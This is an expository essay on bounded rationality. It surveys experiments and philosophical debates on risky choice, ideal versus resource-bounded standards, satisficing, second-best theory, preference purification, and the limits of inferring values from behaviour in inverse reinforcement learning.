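Utility-weighted sampling, a theory by Falk Lieder and his co-authors, explains why a person with little time to think might do well to imagine disasters more often than they happen, even though this looks like a mistake. In their 2016 talk, *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, they cited a survey in which 38% of Americans said the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas, although terrorist attacks are rare.

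Suppose a woman is considering a trip that has a 99% chance of being pleasant, worth 10 units of utility, and a 1% chance of ending in disaster, worth −500. On average the trip is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so she should go. She only has time to imagine the trip five times. If each imagined trip has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, there is a 95% chance that she won't imagine the disaster, and so will go. She would be just as likely to go if the disaster were worth −2,000, even though the trip would then be worth −10.1 on average.

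With a simple version of utility-weighted sampling, she does the following:

1. She imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how far their utility is from the average.
2. She gives each imagined outcome a weight to correct for having imagined it too often or too rarely.
3. She adds up the weighted utilities, divides by the total weight, and goes if the result is positive.

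With only two possible outcomes, the first step always makes her imagine each one half the time. The second step weights each imagined disaster by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each imagined pleasant trip by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With five imagined trips, she now makes the right decision about 81% of the time, whether the loss from a disaster is 500 or 2,000. But when the trip is worth taking, she stays at home 19% of the time, compared with 5% before.

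The first step seems to require her to know the average utility already, which is what she is trying to find out. A rough guess would do, but she would then no longer imagine the two outcomes equally often.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, show that their model can explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen. They also use it to explain biases in memory and in choices between gambles, whether people read the odds or learn them by experience. The model is more credible because one mechanism explains several biases, though psychologists already knew about many of them. A more direct test is to ask people which outcomes they think of. A 2026 paper by Spicer and colleagues, listed by the University of Warwick, reports that the outcomes people generate in risky choices are a biased sample, and that each one depends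 partly on those before it.

Unlike decision by sampling, this theory assumes utilities without explaining where they come from. A person has to know how bad a disaster would be before its badness can affect how often she imagines it.

### Gambles without the risk

If people make cautious choices because sums are hard to judge, they should make similar choices when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. Participants valued this set both as a lottery, which paid the contents of one box opened at random, and as what Oprea calls a mirror, which paid the average of all 100 boxes, or $22.50 for certain. Anyone who valued the mirror at anything other than $22.50 was making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

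In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Their valuations of the lotteries showed the well-known fourfold pattern. People overvalued small chances of winning money and undervalued large ones. With losses they did the reverse, overestimating how bad a small chance of losing was and underestimating how bad a large one was. They also showed loss aversion, giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to explain results like these. It is the best-known alternative to expected utility theory as a description of how people choose.

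The same patterns appeared with the mirrors. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong as with the lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Using a different method of asking for values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, though he doesn't deny that people have real preferences about risk. In a version with students and five times the money, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong with the mirrors as with the lotteries, and loss aversion 54%.

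Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* and found that 75% of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The median answers of the other 25% were correct for the mirrors but still followed prospect theory for the lotteries. Simonsohn also reports on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

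Confused participants can produce the fourfold pattern by accident. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will choose $12.50 on average. That is too much for a 10% chance of $25, which has an expected value of $2.50, and too little for a 90% chance, which has an expected value of $22.50.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that people made fewer mistakes as they went along. Among those who made no mistakes, the mean valuations of the mirrors still show both patterns, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remains strong. About 75% of errors were in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

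This shows that the critics' result depends partly on using the median, but it doesn't address the possibility that people answered at random. If people chose values for the 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chances at random, with every value between $0 and $25 equally likely, about 82% of their errors would also be in that direction. Careless answers in both tasks could also produce some of the correlation. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) argues that Oprea's method of asking for values fails a basic test of whether people give higher values to obviously better options.

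One way to avoid this is to ask people to choose between two options, such as $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25. Random answers then push the results towards an even split. Studies of this kind have had conflicting results. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with lotteries and mirrors, but Wu found large differences.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied caution over small gambles and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a safer option to a riskier one but switch when both chances of winning fall by the same proportion. They took steps to make clear which tasks involved no risk, and checked whether each participant understood. Among participants who did, both patterns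 were strong in tasks with risk but much weaker in tasks without it.

So confusion probably explains much of Oprea's most striking result, that the patterns are about as strong without risk. This is less of a problem for Khaw and colleagues' account. In their experiment, occasional careless answers would move each choice towards an even split but would not, by themselves, change the prize size at which a student gambled half the time.

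### Misread values or no values

Khaw and colleagues describe people who know what they want but misjudge how to get it, whereas Stewart and colleagues describe people who can say what they want even though they have no stored value to consult. Both theories predict that answers will vary at random and depend on context, so finding either pattern can't show which theory is right.

The two theories do disagree about what happens when a person can process more. If the person in the earlier example gets 100 signals instead of ten, then after the week of small sums she estimates the $25 at $26 and the $55 at $54. Half of $54 is $27, which is more than $26, so she gambles, as she does after the week of large sums. The greater precision has removed the effect of context on her choice. But if she ranks sums against those she remembers, remembering hundreds from the week instead of five only makes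 her more certain of where each sum ranks. She still takes the $25 after the small sums and gambles after the large ones.

Someone who thinks for longer may also remember sums from earlier in her life, which would make her answers in the two weeks more similar. So a stable answer doesn't prove that she had a value all along, since it could also reflect a stable history. Someone with the same aims who had spent her life dealing with larger sums would give equally stable answers, but they could be different from hers.

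In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) found in a large set of experimental data that the noise in people's choices varies with the costs and benefits of effort. They also estimate that ignoring errors from inattention can distort a typical person's measured risk aversion by 50%. This fits the idea that people have a real attitude to risk and consult it more carefully when it matters. But someone who judges sums by ranking them against others she remembers would also give steadier answers if she made the effort to remember more of them.

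People could also have definite values in some respects and none in others. Khaw and colleagues don't expect anyone to choose $20 over $22, even if their sense of the two sums is noisy, because they can compare the numbers. Someone may firmly prefer more money and a shorter commute but have no stored rate of exchange between them. Bernheim and colleagues found that people who lacked confidence in a choice often didn't think they had chosen badly. Some worried that the gamble would turn out badly and others were nearly indifferent, but some saw more than one reasonable way to judge the options.

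Most of these experiments involve small sums of money, so researchers can say which answer would be correct if the participant only wanted more money. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) extends the approach to generosity. Participants made 240 choices between keeping a payment and giving one to someone else, then did 200 number comparisons that had right answers. Comparing the two tasks can help separate participants' concern for others from their trouble with numbers, but it can't show how much they ought to care about others.

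The choice among the three job offers is harder still, because there is no right answer to measure her mistakes against. If she decides anew each time how much pay, interest and commuting matter, based on whatever jobs she happens to remember, someone has to decide which jobs she should compare the offers with before anyone can restate her preferences.

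## Whether ideal and bounded standards compete

The person with three job offers has circular preferences, which are irrational by the ideal standard. Her quick way of comparing jobs may still be the best she could have used by a bounded standard, which takes her limits into account. Philosophers disagree about whether these verdicts contradict each other.

### Two readings of bounded rationality

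Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, distinguishes a weak reading of bounded rationality from a strong one. On the weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are two kinds of assessment, and the same person can pass one and fail the other. On the strong reading, there is only one kind of rationality, and theories that ignore limits are wrong about it. Thorstad leans towards the strong reading but leaves both open.

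Thorstad's argument rests on a comparison with physical action. Nobody thinks a person is irrational because she doesn't lift a five-ton boulder, and we have no second notion of rational action that ignores how strong people are. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood illustrates ideally rational beliefs with an imaginary angel inside the thinker's head, who knows everything about her mind and does any calculation she needs. Thorstad answers that we aren't angels, and that the structure of our minds affects what is rational for us just as the structure of our bodies does.

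Some limits make an act impossible, while others only make it a poor use of time and energy. A person can't lift a boulder. She could walk from Oxford to London, but it would usually be irrational because the train saves time and energy. The principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, applies only to the first kind of limit. Most of the shortcuts that resource-rationality recommends are like taking the train. A person could take seven mental samples instead of three, but she has better uses for the time. Defenders of expected utility can accept this by treating thinking as an action whose time and effort count against it. The principle matters mainly for tasks that nobody can do, such as checking a lifetime's beliefs for every possible contradiction.

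### What "can" means

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr (2022) defends ideal epistemology, the study of what perfectly rational thinkers without cognitive limits would believe. She argues that the meaning of "can" depends on what the speaker treats as already settled. She thinks some of her points extend to preferences.

In one of Carr's examples, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00 p.m. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because the second sets aside the possibility that she returns the books on time. Similarly, Carr says a person ought never to forget any of her evidence, but if she does forget some, her beliefs should fit what she remembers. The ideal and the bounded "ought" both pick out the best open possibility using the same ranking, and differ only in which possibilities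 count as open.

If Carr is right, the principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't refute ideal rationality. The principle also can't require that people be able to change their beliefs at will. People with somatoparaphrenia, a delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, invent elaborate explanations when shown proof that the limb is theirs. Carr treats this as a clear case of irrationality, even though in one sense they can't believe otherwise. In a weaker sense they can, because they have the concepts needed to think "this is my limb".

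Supporters of the strong reading can reply that not every "ought" is a demand on someone. It would be best if a bystander lifted the boulder off a trapped man, but we don't criticise her for failing to. Calling someone irrational, however, usually is a criticism. The dispute is therefore partly about whether falling short of an ideal is a fault in the person or just a fact about how far she is from something better, and Carr's shared ranking doesn't settle that question.

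### Carr's charge against bounded standards

Carr defends ideals against objections and also argues that bounded standards depend on convention and context in a way that ideal ones do not.

Carr illustrates the role of convention with a character called Fictional Lagrange, who infers directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so it can't take him from truth to falsehood, but most epistemologists who allow for human limits would call it a lucky guess. Carr follows Sinan Dogramaci in explaining why. People call inferences rational or irrational to encourage one another to use the same reliable rules, so that they can trust what others tell them. No community can keep track of every valid rule, so it settles on a small set, and a different set would have worked just as well. Thinkers without limits could use all the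 valid rules, so they wouldn't need to choose a set.

Thorstad answers that bounded standards don't need this account of what the word "rational" is for. We could say instead that each person should use the method available to her that makes her own beliefs most accurate. On that view, Fictional Lagrange does nothing wrong if he can reliably make such leaps.

Her argument about context is harder to answer. We excuse people for having limited memory, computing power and processing speed. We don't excuse them for delusions, implicit biases, unreliable heuristics or an inflated opinion of their own driving. Carr considers two explanations for the difference and rejects both:

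- The limits we excuse might be the universal ones. But many of the others are just as widespread, and if Fictional Lagrange turned out to be real, the rest of us wouldn't become irrational for needing a proof.
- The limits we don't excuse might be the ones people can reduce. But people can also improve their memory and their deductive skills, for example with mnemonics, practice or stimulants.

She concludes that wherever we draw the line, we could have drawn it somewhere else.

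### Cognitive architecture as the dividing line

Thorstad proposes that the only internal limits we should hold fixed are those of a person's cognitive architecture, the features of her mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. These include the capacity of her working memory but not the beliefs she currently holds in it. Architecture varies between individuals, so the standard can be more demanding for someone who thinks faster. He argues that nobody can change her architecture at the moment of choice, so the question is what she should do with the one she has. He grants that the line between architecture and other internal limits may not be perfectly sharp. But most philosophers accept that some ignorance is blameworthy and some isn't, even though they disagree about where to draw that line.

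The proposal sorts most of Carr's examples as we would expect. Someone who uses an unreliable heuristic, for instance, could have run a better one on the same architecture. Forgetting is harder to classify. Thorstad says that forgetting a partner's birthday isn't an architectural fact, so a person can be rationally criticised for it if people can ever be rationally criticised for forgetting. But when the day comes, she can't recall the date, just as she can't enlarge her memory. His reason for holding architecture fixed therefore applies to the forgotten date too. We could criticise her for not writing it down last week, but that would be a criticism of her earlier conduct rather than of her forgetting.

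Implicit bias raises the same problem. Thorstad doesn't think it is part of anyone's architecture, so his view allows us to criticise it. He adds that researchers still disagree about what implicit bias is, and philosophers about whether it makes people irrational or just blameworthy. An employer probably can't get rid of a bias in the moment it takes to form an impression, but she could have removed the names from the applications beforehand.

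The proposal may excuse too much in the case of somatoparaphrenia. If a brain injury has changed a person's fixed machinery, her delusion could result from her architecture, and then we couldn't call it irrational. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus raise a more general version of this worry in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. An architecture constrains everything a brain does, so if we count enough as architecture, it becomes meaningless to say that people do the best they can within it. Davis and Marcus doubt that limited resources can explain why people drive drunk or die taking selfies.

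Thorstad has given Carr a principled line, but "ought" implies "can" would draw a different one. A better reason for Thorstad's line is that, when deciding which habits and methods to recommend to someone, we should hold fixed whatever no habit or method could change. A diary would have helped her remember the birthday, but nothing would have given her an unlimited memory. This approach gives the right answers about forgetting and bias, but it judges how a person goes about things over time more than whether she is irrational at a given moment.

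### Whether resource-rationality has authority

Even if we agree on a person's limits, we can still ask why she ought to make the best use of what she has. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a method for studying the mind, but he doesn't think its supporters have shown that people ought to reason as it prescribes. To show that, they would have to explain where its authority comes from and what counts as a mistake.

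Colombo doubts that the usual arguments for expected utility carry over to resource-rationality. One argument is that incoherent beliefs expose a person to guaranteed losses. Resource-rationality allows some incoherence when removing it would take too much effort, so this argument can't support it. Another argument, which carries over better, is that a person who always maximises expected utility is likely to do well in the long run. The same should be true of someone who uses the method with the highest expected utility after subtracting for the effort of thinking, as long as she compares herself only with people who have the same limits.

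Resource-rationality would then depend on expected utility theory for its justification. What a person should aim for would be the same under both standards, which would differ only in how to judge someone who can't calculate it. But this justification won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory.

Another option is to show that resource-rational strategies help organisms survive and reproduce. Colombo points out that it would be circular to show this with the same cost-benefit calculation that defines the standard. Showing it would also tell us little about someone choosing a job, who usually wants more than to survive and have children.

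Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may have to use heuristics to choose their heuristics, so they will sometimes choose the wrong one. Colombo says we can't call this an error until someone specifies how close to the best choice a person has to come.

### A sensible method and a bad booking

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes a similar problem. A woman needs a hotel room for a conference. She wants to pay less than $150, stay within five miles of the venue, and have at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She satisfices, in Simon's term, by taking the first room that meets all four of these aspiration levels. She turns down an excellent $100 room with a very good rewards programme because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory room at the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change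 her booking.

Her method is quick partly because it ignores so much. It makes no difference to her whether a room costs $149 or $1, and a low price can't make up for an extra mile. Suppose that over many trips, comparing everything carefully would get her rooms worth 80 units on average but take 40 units' worth of time. Satisficing would get her rooms worth 60 and take 5. Satisficing is the better method, since it leaves her with 55 units instead of 40. But on this trip she turned down a room worth, say, 80 and booked one worth 50.

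It seems paradoxical that a rational method could produce an irrational choice. Most philosophers would like to avoid the paradox, but in 1921 the economist Frank Knight accepted it, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

A second puzzle concerns how she came to choose that method. Thorstad explains it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement, which is problem D₀. She could think about it in several ways, so she also has to choose a way of deciding, which is problem D₁. She could make that choice in several ways too, which gives her D₂, and so on. Each problem takes account of something the previous one left out, so it is hard to say which one she should solve. If the rational amount to save depends on solving all of them, there may be no rational amount.

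### Three answers to the puzzles

Simon's idea of procedural rationality suggests an answer to the first puzzle. Whether a choice is rational depends on the method that produced it, so the hotel booking is rational and there is no paradox. Some theorists deal with the regress in a similar way. The economist Barton Lipman continues the series of problems, past every finite level, until adding another makes no difference. He then looks for the best option at that point, and everything below inherits its status from that option. It isn't clear that such solutions always exist. Thorstad reports that Philippe Mongin found one only for people whose way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the world is like, which would make them insensitive to evidence.

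Thorstad's main objection uses a well-known question in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. There is evidence that these people have some sense that they might be wrong. Checking every quick answer would take too long, though, and any sensible policy about when to check will let some mistakes through. If a rational policy makes the answers it lets through rational, then "10 cents" is a rational answer, which seems wrong.

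Defenders of Simon's view could say that an answer inherits its rationality only from the reasoning that directly produced it. In the bat-and-ball problem, people replace "$1 more than the ball" with "$1", which is bad reasoning, so their answer would be irrational. But the defenders could then no longer use inheritance to settle the whole regress, and they would still have to call the hotel booking rational, even though the woman herself would want to change it.

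A different answer is to lower the standard. The philosopher Michael Slote holds that an action is right if it is good enough, and the room she booked may well be good enough. Thorstad's objection concerns Slote's example of a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price, although she could get more without delay or risk. It is hard to see why she should turn down the extra money, since she could give it to charity. Lowering the standard also doesn't explain why people take back their mistakes when someone points them out.

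Jon Elster proposes to end the regress by satisficing, which means that at some level the person stops deliberating and acts. Thorstad agrees that the person should stop somewhere but says Elster's proposal doesn't explain why it is rational to stop there. To satisfice, she has to set aspiration levels and decide where to look first, and she could deliberate about those choices too.

Thorstad himself argues that there is no paradox, because we should judge choices and methods separately and require the best in each case. He calls this level separation. We compare the room she booked with the other rooms, and satisficing with other ways of choosing. The effort of thinking counts against a method but not against a room. In the example, satisficing is rational because 55 is more than 40, and the booking is irrational because 50 is less than 80.

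The regress also becomes less serious, because each level has its own question and its own answer, and a person faces only the questions on which she has a real choice. At a twelfth level, say, the rational thing may be not to deliberate at all.

Both verdicts can matter. Thorstad imagines a mother who is so busy with work and bills that she takes out a loan she can't repay, and her family loses their home. She made a bad choice, but she had divided her attention sensibly between the problems she faced. Some people believe that nobody should become homeless except through her own irrational choices. Whether they think society owes this family a home depends on whether they judge the loan or how she came to take it. Thorstad thinks we should usually give the way someone reached a decision at least as much weight as the decision itself.

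Level separation leaves open what information we should use when we judge a choice. The woman had already looked at the six-mile room, so she could have made a better booking with what she knew. The person in Savage's example, who bets on a remote digit of π, could name the right digit as easily as any other, but she doesn't know which one it is. If we judge her bet by everything that follows logically from what she knows, only one digit is a rational choice, and almost everyone will bet irrationally. If we judge it by the probabilities she assigns, presumably one in ten for each digit, all the digits are equally good choices.

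Neither option suits Thorstad well. The first applies the ideal standard to choices and a bounded standard to methods, which is close to the weak reading that he finds less attractive. The second implies that someone who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents would be rational to bet on it, which he wants to deny.

### Whether an ideal guides people who cannot reach it

An ideal could be useful to people even if they aren't at fault for falling short of it. Carr compares it to a library's rules, which tell people to return books on time and to pay a fine if they don't. A theory of rationality could likewise describe the best state and then a series of fallbacks. Amartya Sen objected that we don't need a theory of ideal justice to compare two options, just as a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. His objection also applies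 to ideal theories of rationality.

Carr doesn't accept that the best fallback is always to get as close to the ideal as possible, and economists have long known of a problem with that view. Suppose the person with the job offers always underestimates her journey by ten minutes, but also habitually leaves ten minutes early. She arrives on time. If she dropped the habit and kept the mistaken belief, she would have one fewer flaw but would be late every day.

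Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied cases like this in 1956 and called their account the theory of the second best. Lawson (2021) explains in *The Epistemology of Second Best* that if we can't meet every condition for the best result, meeting as many as we can may not help.

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, points out that people mean several things by getting close to an ideal. One is copying the ideal's features, which is clearly a bad rule. If the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100, and nobody comes, we shouldn't still make the cake. Another is keeping the relationships between those features, such as one piece of cake per guest. That rule still makes sense when there are no guests, but Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that keeping such relationships can also fail.

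Daoust illustrates the theorem with someone whose welfare depends on the amounts of apples, bananas and cherries she has:

welfare = ab + bc + ca.

She can have any amounts for which a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1. At the best point, a little more of any fruit adds the same welfare per unit of her limit used. Suppose something like a tax on apples makes her stop buying apples at a point where a little more would still add twice as much welfare per unit as a little more of the cherries. She could still keep the ideal relationship between bananas and cherries, which here means having equal amounts. The table compares this with the best she can do.

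| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Restriction, bananas and cherries kept equal | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 1.097 |
| Restriction, best available | 0.328 | 0.626 | 0.946 | 1.108 |

She does slightly better by giving up the second ideal relationship as well. This can happen when the effect of one thing depends on how much there is of another. Petrol is useless without a car, a second car matters more when the first breaks down, and someone who enjoys both drinking and driving is worse off if she combines them. When things don't interact like this, it is safe to bring each as close to the ideal as possible.

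Daoust finds the same effect in beliefs. In one of his examples, a person cannot reach the ideal because she can hold only certain combinations of degrees of belief. She comes closest overall by giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to about 0.94. This is compatible with Staffel's results on degrees of incoherence, because those concern someone who is free to adjust all her beliefs.

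But Daoust made up that restriction, and he acknowledges that the theorem fits limits on thinking poorly. The theorem deals with restrictions on the beliefs a person can end up with, not on how many steps of reasoning she can carry out. It therefore gives us a reason not to assume that more coherence is always better, but doesn't show that people usually lose by becoming more coherent. To find that out, we would have to compare the methods they could use.

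An ideal could also tell us how to measure success without describing a state for people to approach. Thorstad contrasts this with the view of Robert Pasnau, who starts from the most perfect state that humans could reach and asks how much of it we can expect of ordinary people. For someone judging from memory, the perfect state might be to consider everything she remembers. Taking a single mental sample is about as far from that as possible, but it can be the best thing to do when time is short. We can see why if we weigh what a method gains against the time and effort it takes.

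It can also be hard to work out what an ideal version of a person would think. Comparing the two is fair only if they have the same information, and Daoust argues in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that this is sometimes impossible. For example, someone may know that she often makes arithmetic mistakes, which gives her good reason to check her sums. An agent who never makes such mistakes couldn't know this about herself and would have no reason to check.

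Replying to Carr in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), Daoust argues that people who want robust norms must check that the main results for ideal thinkers also hold in other conditions. He adds that we need theories of limited thinkers to understand the fundamental nature of rational belief, whereas Carr thinks only ideal epistemology can reveal it.

Carr and Daoust use "robust" differently. Carr means that a standard doesn't depend on convention or context, while Daoust is asking whether a result still holds when the idealising assumptions fail. Markowitz's investment model is robust in Carr's sense but not in Daoust's. Its advice doesn't depend on convention, but it is no longer reliably the best once an investor has to estimate the risks and returns.

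## Inferring a person's values from imperfect choices

We can't infer a person's values from her choices without assuming something about how well she chooses. If she turns down a well-paid job, she may care little about money, or she may have misread the offer. An observer who assumes that she always chooses well has to conclude that the refusal reflects her values. An observer who allows for her limits can treat some of her choices as mistakes, but then has to decide which ones.

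Economists face this problem when they measure how well off people are, and computer scientists face it when they build systems that learn what people want.

### Treating inconsistent choices as mistakes

Traditional welfare economics assumes that people have consistent preferences and are better off when they get what they prefer. Experiments have made the first assumption hard to defend. In one, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given a mug and then asked at what prices they would sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with money.

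Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning, and judge her welfare by those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Their standard is close to what an unbounded version of the person would do.

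Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker developed a statistical method for professionals who decide on someone else's behalf. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments, but whose answers conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the parts that she regards as biases, such as the extra weight on losses, and uses the remaining utility function to choose the treatment.

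If the extra weight on losses in the mug experiment is an error, a mug is worth $3.12, the value given by students who had no mug. But people may appreciate a mug properly only once they own it, in which case the owners' $7.12 is right and the other students undervalued the mug. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, so we can't tell from the inconsistency which valuation to correct.

### The rational agent inside

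In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. On this model, the inner agent forms consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, miscalculation and weak will. Purifying someone's preferences means recovering what the inner agent would have chosen. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no good psychological reason to think that people contain such an agent.

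Infante and his co-authors develop their main example from one of Sunstein and Thaler's. Joe eats in a cafeteria, where he takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter, and he would even pay slightly more for it. The director wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's purified preferences, meaning what he would choose if he made no errors. Infante and his co-authors imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They ask whether he would choose the same food wherever it stood.

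SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula that combines these facts into a single correct answer, and without one his extra computing power doesn't help. He accepts that being at the front doesn't make a cake more valuable. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is there, and he has no reason to resist. Infante and colleagues conclude that he could follow this inclination without reasoning incorrectly. If so, Joe's inconsistency doesn't show that he reasoned incorrectly either.

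A defender of purification could insist that a rational agent must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to pick a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. But he would have invented that ranking, so the director couldn't discover it by studying Joe.

Another defence is to identify the inner agent with System 2, psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking, and the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. Infante and his co-authors answer that System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help System 1 with difficult problems, so we can't assume that it could produce consistent preferences by itself.

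They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Many households, for example, pay their energy supplier more than a rival would charge for exactly the same product. We can rank these options by price alone, whereas ranking cake and fruit requires asking how a person weighs one good thing against another.

### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman replies that we can identify purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. In his version of the example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. What we know about the actual Joe is enough to conclude that he would choose fruit if he were rational.

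In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that the term "inner agent" only ever meant an assumed capacity to reach consistent judgements by correct reasoning, and that Hausman still relies on such a capacity. In their example, Joe cares about his health but also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which mood reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

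Hausman's argument is stronger if Joe's regret doesn't change with his surroundings. If he wishes he could refuse the cake even while he is hungry and looking at it, we have a reason to treat the fruit as what he really prefers. Infante and his co-authors have shown only that some regret does change with surroundings.

Defenders of purification can also set aside the question of how Joe thinks. The inner agent seems necessary only if we judge preferences by Simon's procedural idea of rationality. A structural idea of rationality requires only that preferences fit together. Joe's purified preferences are then those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. The imaginary Joe is a standard of comparison, so nothing like him has to exist inside the real Joe's head.

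But a person may have several closest consistent versions. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to take the cake. He could become consistent with a single change, either by giving up the cake or by giving up on his health. We could break the tie using the knowledge that health is usually good for people. That makes sense if Joe's preferences are only evidence of what is good for him, because we can then combine them with other evidence. Someone who thinks that being well off just consists in getting what one prefers can't break the tie this way.

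Such general knowledge about people also has limits. We probably can't use it to work out whether the person with the three job offers should favour pay or a short commute.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that purified preferences can't serve economists who want to respect people's own views about their interests. If the preferences are real mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement. That is implausible for people who give the usual answers to Allais's problem, since they don't seem weak-willed. If the preferences are hypothetical, they may have little to do with the actual person. If a person already had all publicly available information, she might have no wish to read or learn, but we can't infer from this whether reading is in her interest now.

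Thoma starts instead from a person's direct desires, for things such as good taste, health and low prices. The person forms a preference from these only when she has to choose, a view shared by psychologists who think preferences are constructed. She has made a mistake if she misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and would have chosen differently had she understood them. For all other choices, Thoma defends a rule, proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices vary, her desires are presumably too imprecise to settle which option is better for her, and economists should leave the question open.

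By this rule, neither the cake nor the fruit is better for Joe. None of the three job offers is better than the others either, because the one the person takes depends on the order in which she compares them. The rule avoids inventing a preference in such cases, but it gives no guidance to anyone who has to decide on another person's behalf, like the doctor with the unconscious patient. It also still requires us to know when someone has misunderstood her options, which we often can't tell from her choices.

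### One behaviour, many goals

Computer scientists have proved a general result about how little choices reveal. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers its reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of behaviour into two parts. The reward R is what the agent wants. The planner p is how it chooses, including all its skills and biases. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

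p(R) = π.

An observer can see only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that she already knows it perfectly, so watching for longer would teach her nothing. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For example, a planner could produce π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

The table applies this to Joe, who always takes the food at the front.

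| Reading of Joe | Reward for the front item | Reward for the back item | How he chooses | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally pursues a goal | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Give him the front item |
| Always does worst by the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Give him the back item |
| Has no goal | 0 | 0 | Takes the front item regardless of reward | Nothing helps |

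All three readings predict exactly what he does. So does a more sensible one, in which fruit is worth 1 to him and cake 0.8, but he overvalues whichever is in front by 0.5. With the cake in front, he compares 1.3 with 1 and takes the cake. With the fruit in front, he compares 1.5 with 0.8 and takes the fruit. If we swap the values so that he really prefers cake, the predictions stay the same.

The theorem still applies if we ask Joe what he wants, because his answer is also behavior. An agent that always chose the worst action for its own goals would misreport them too.

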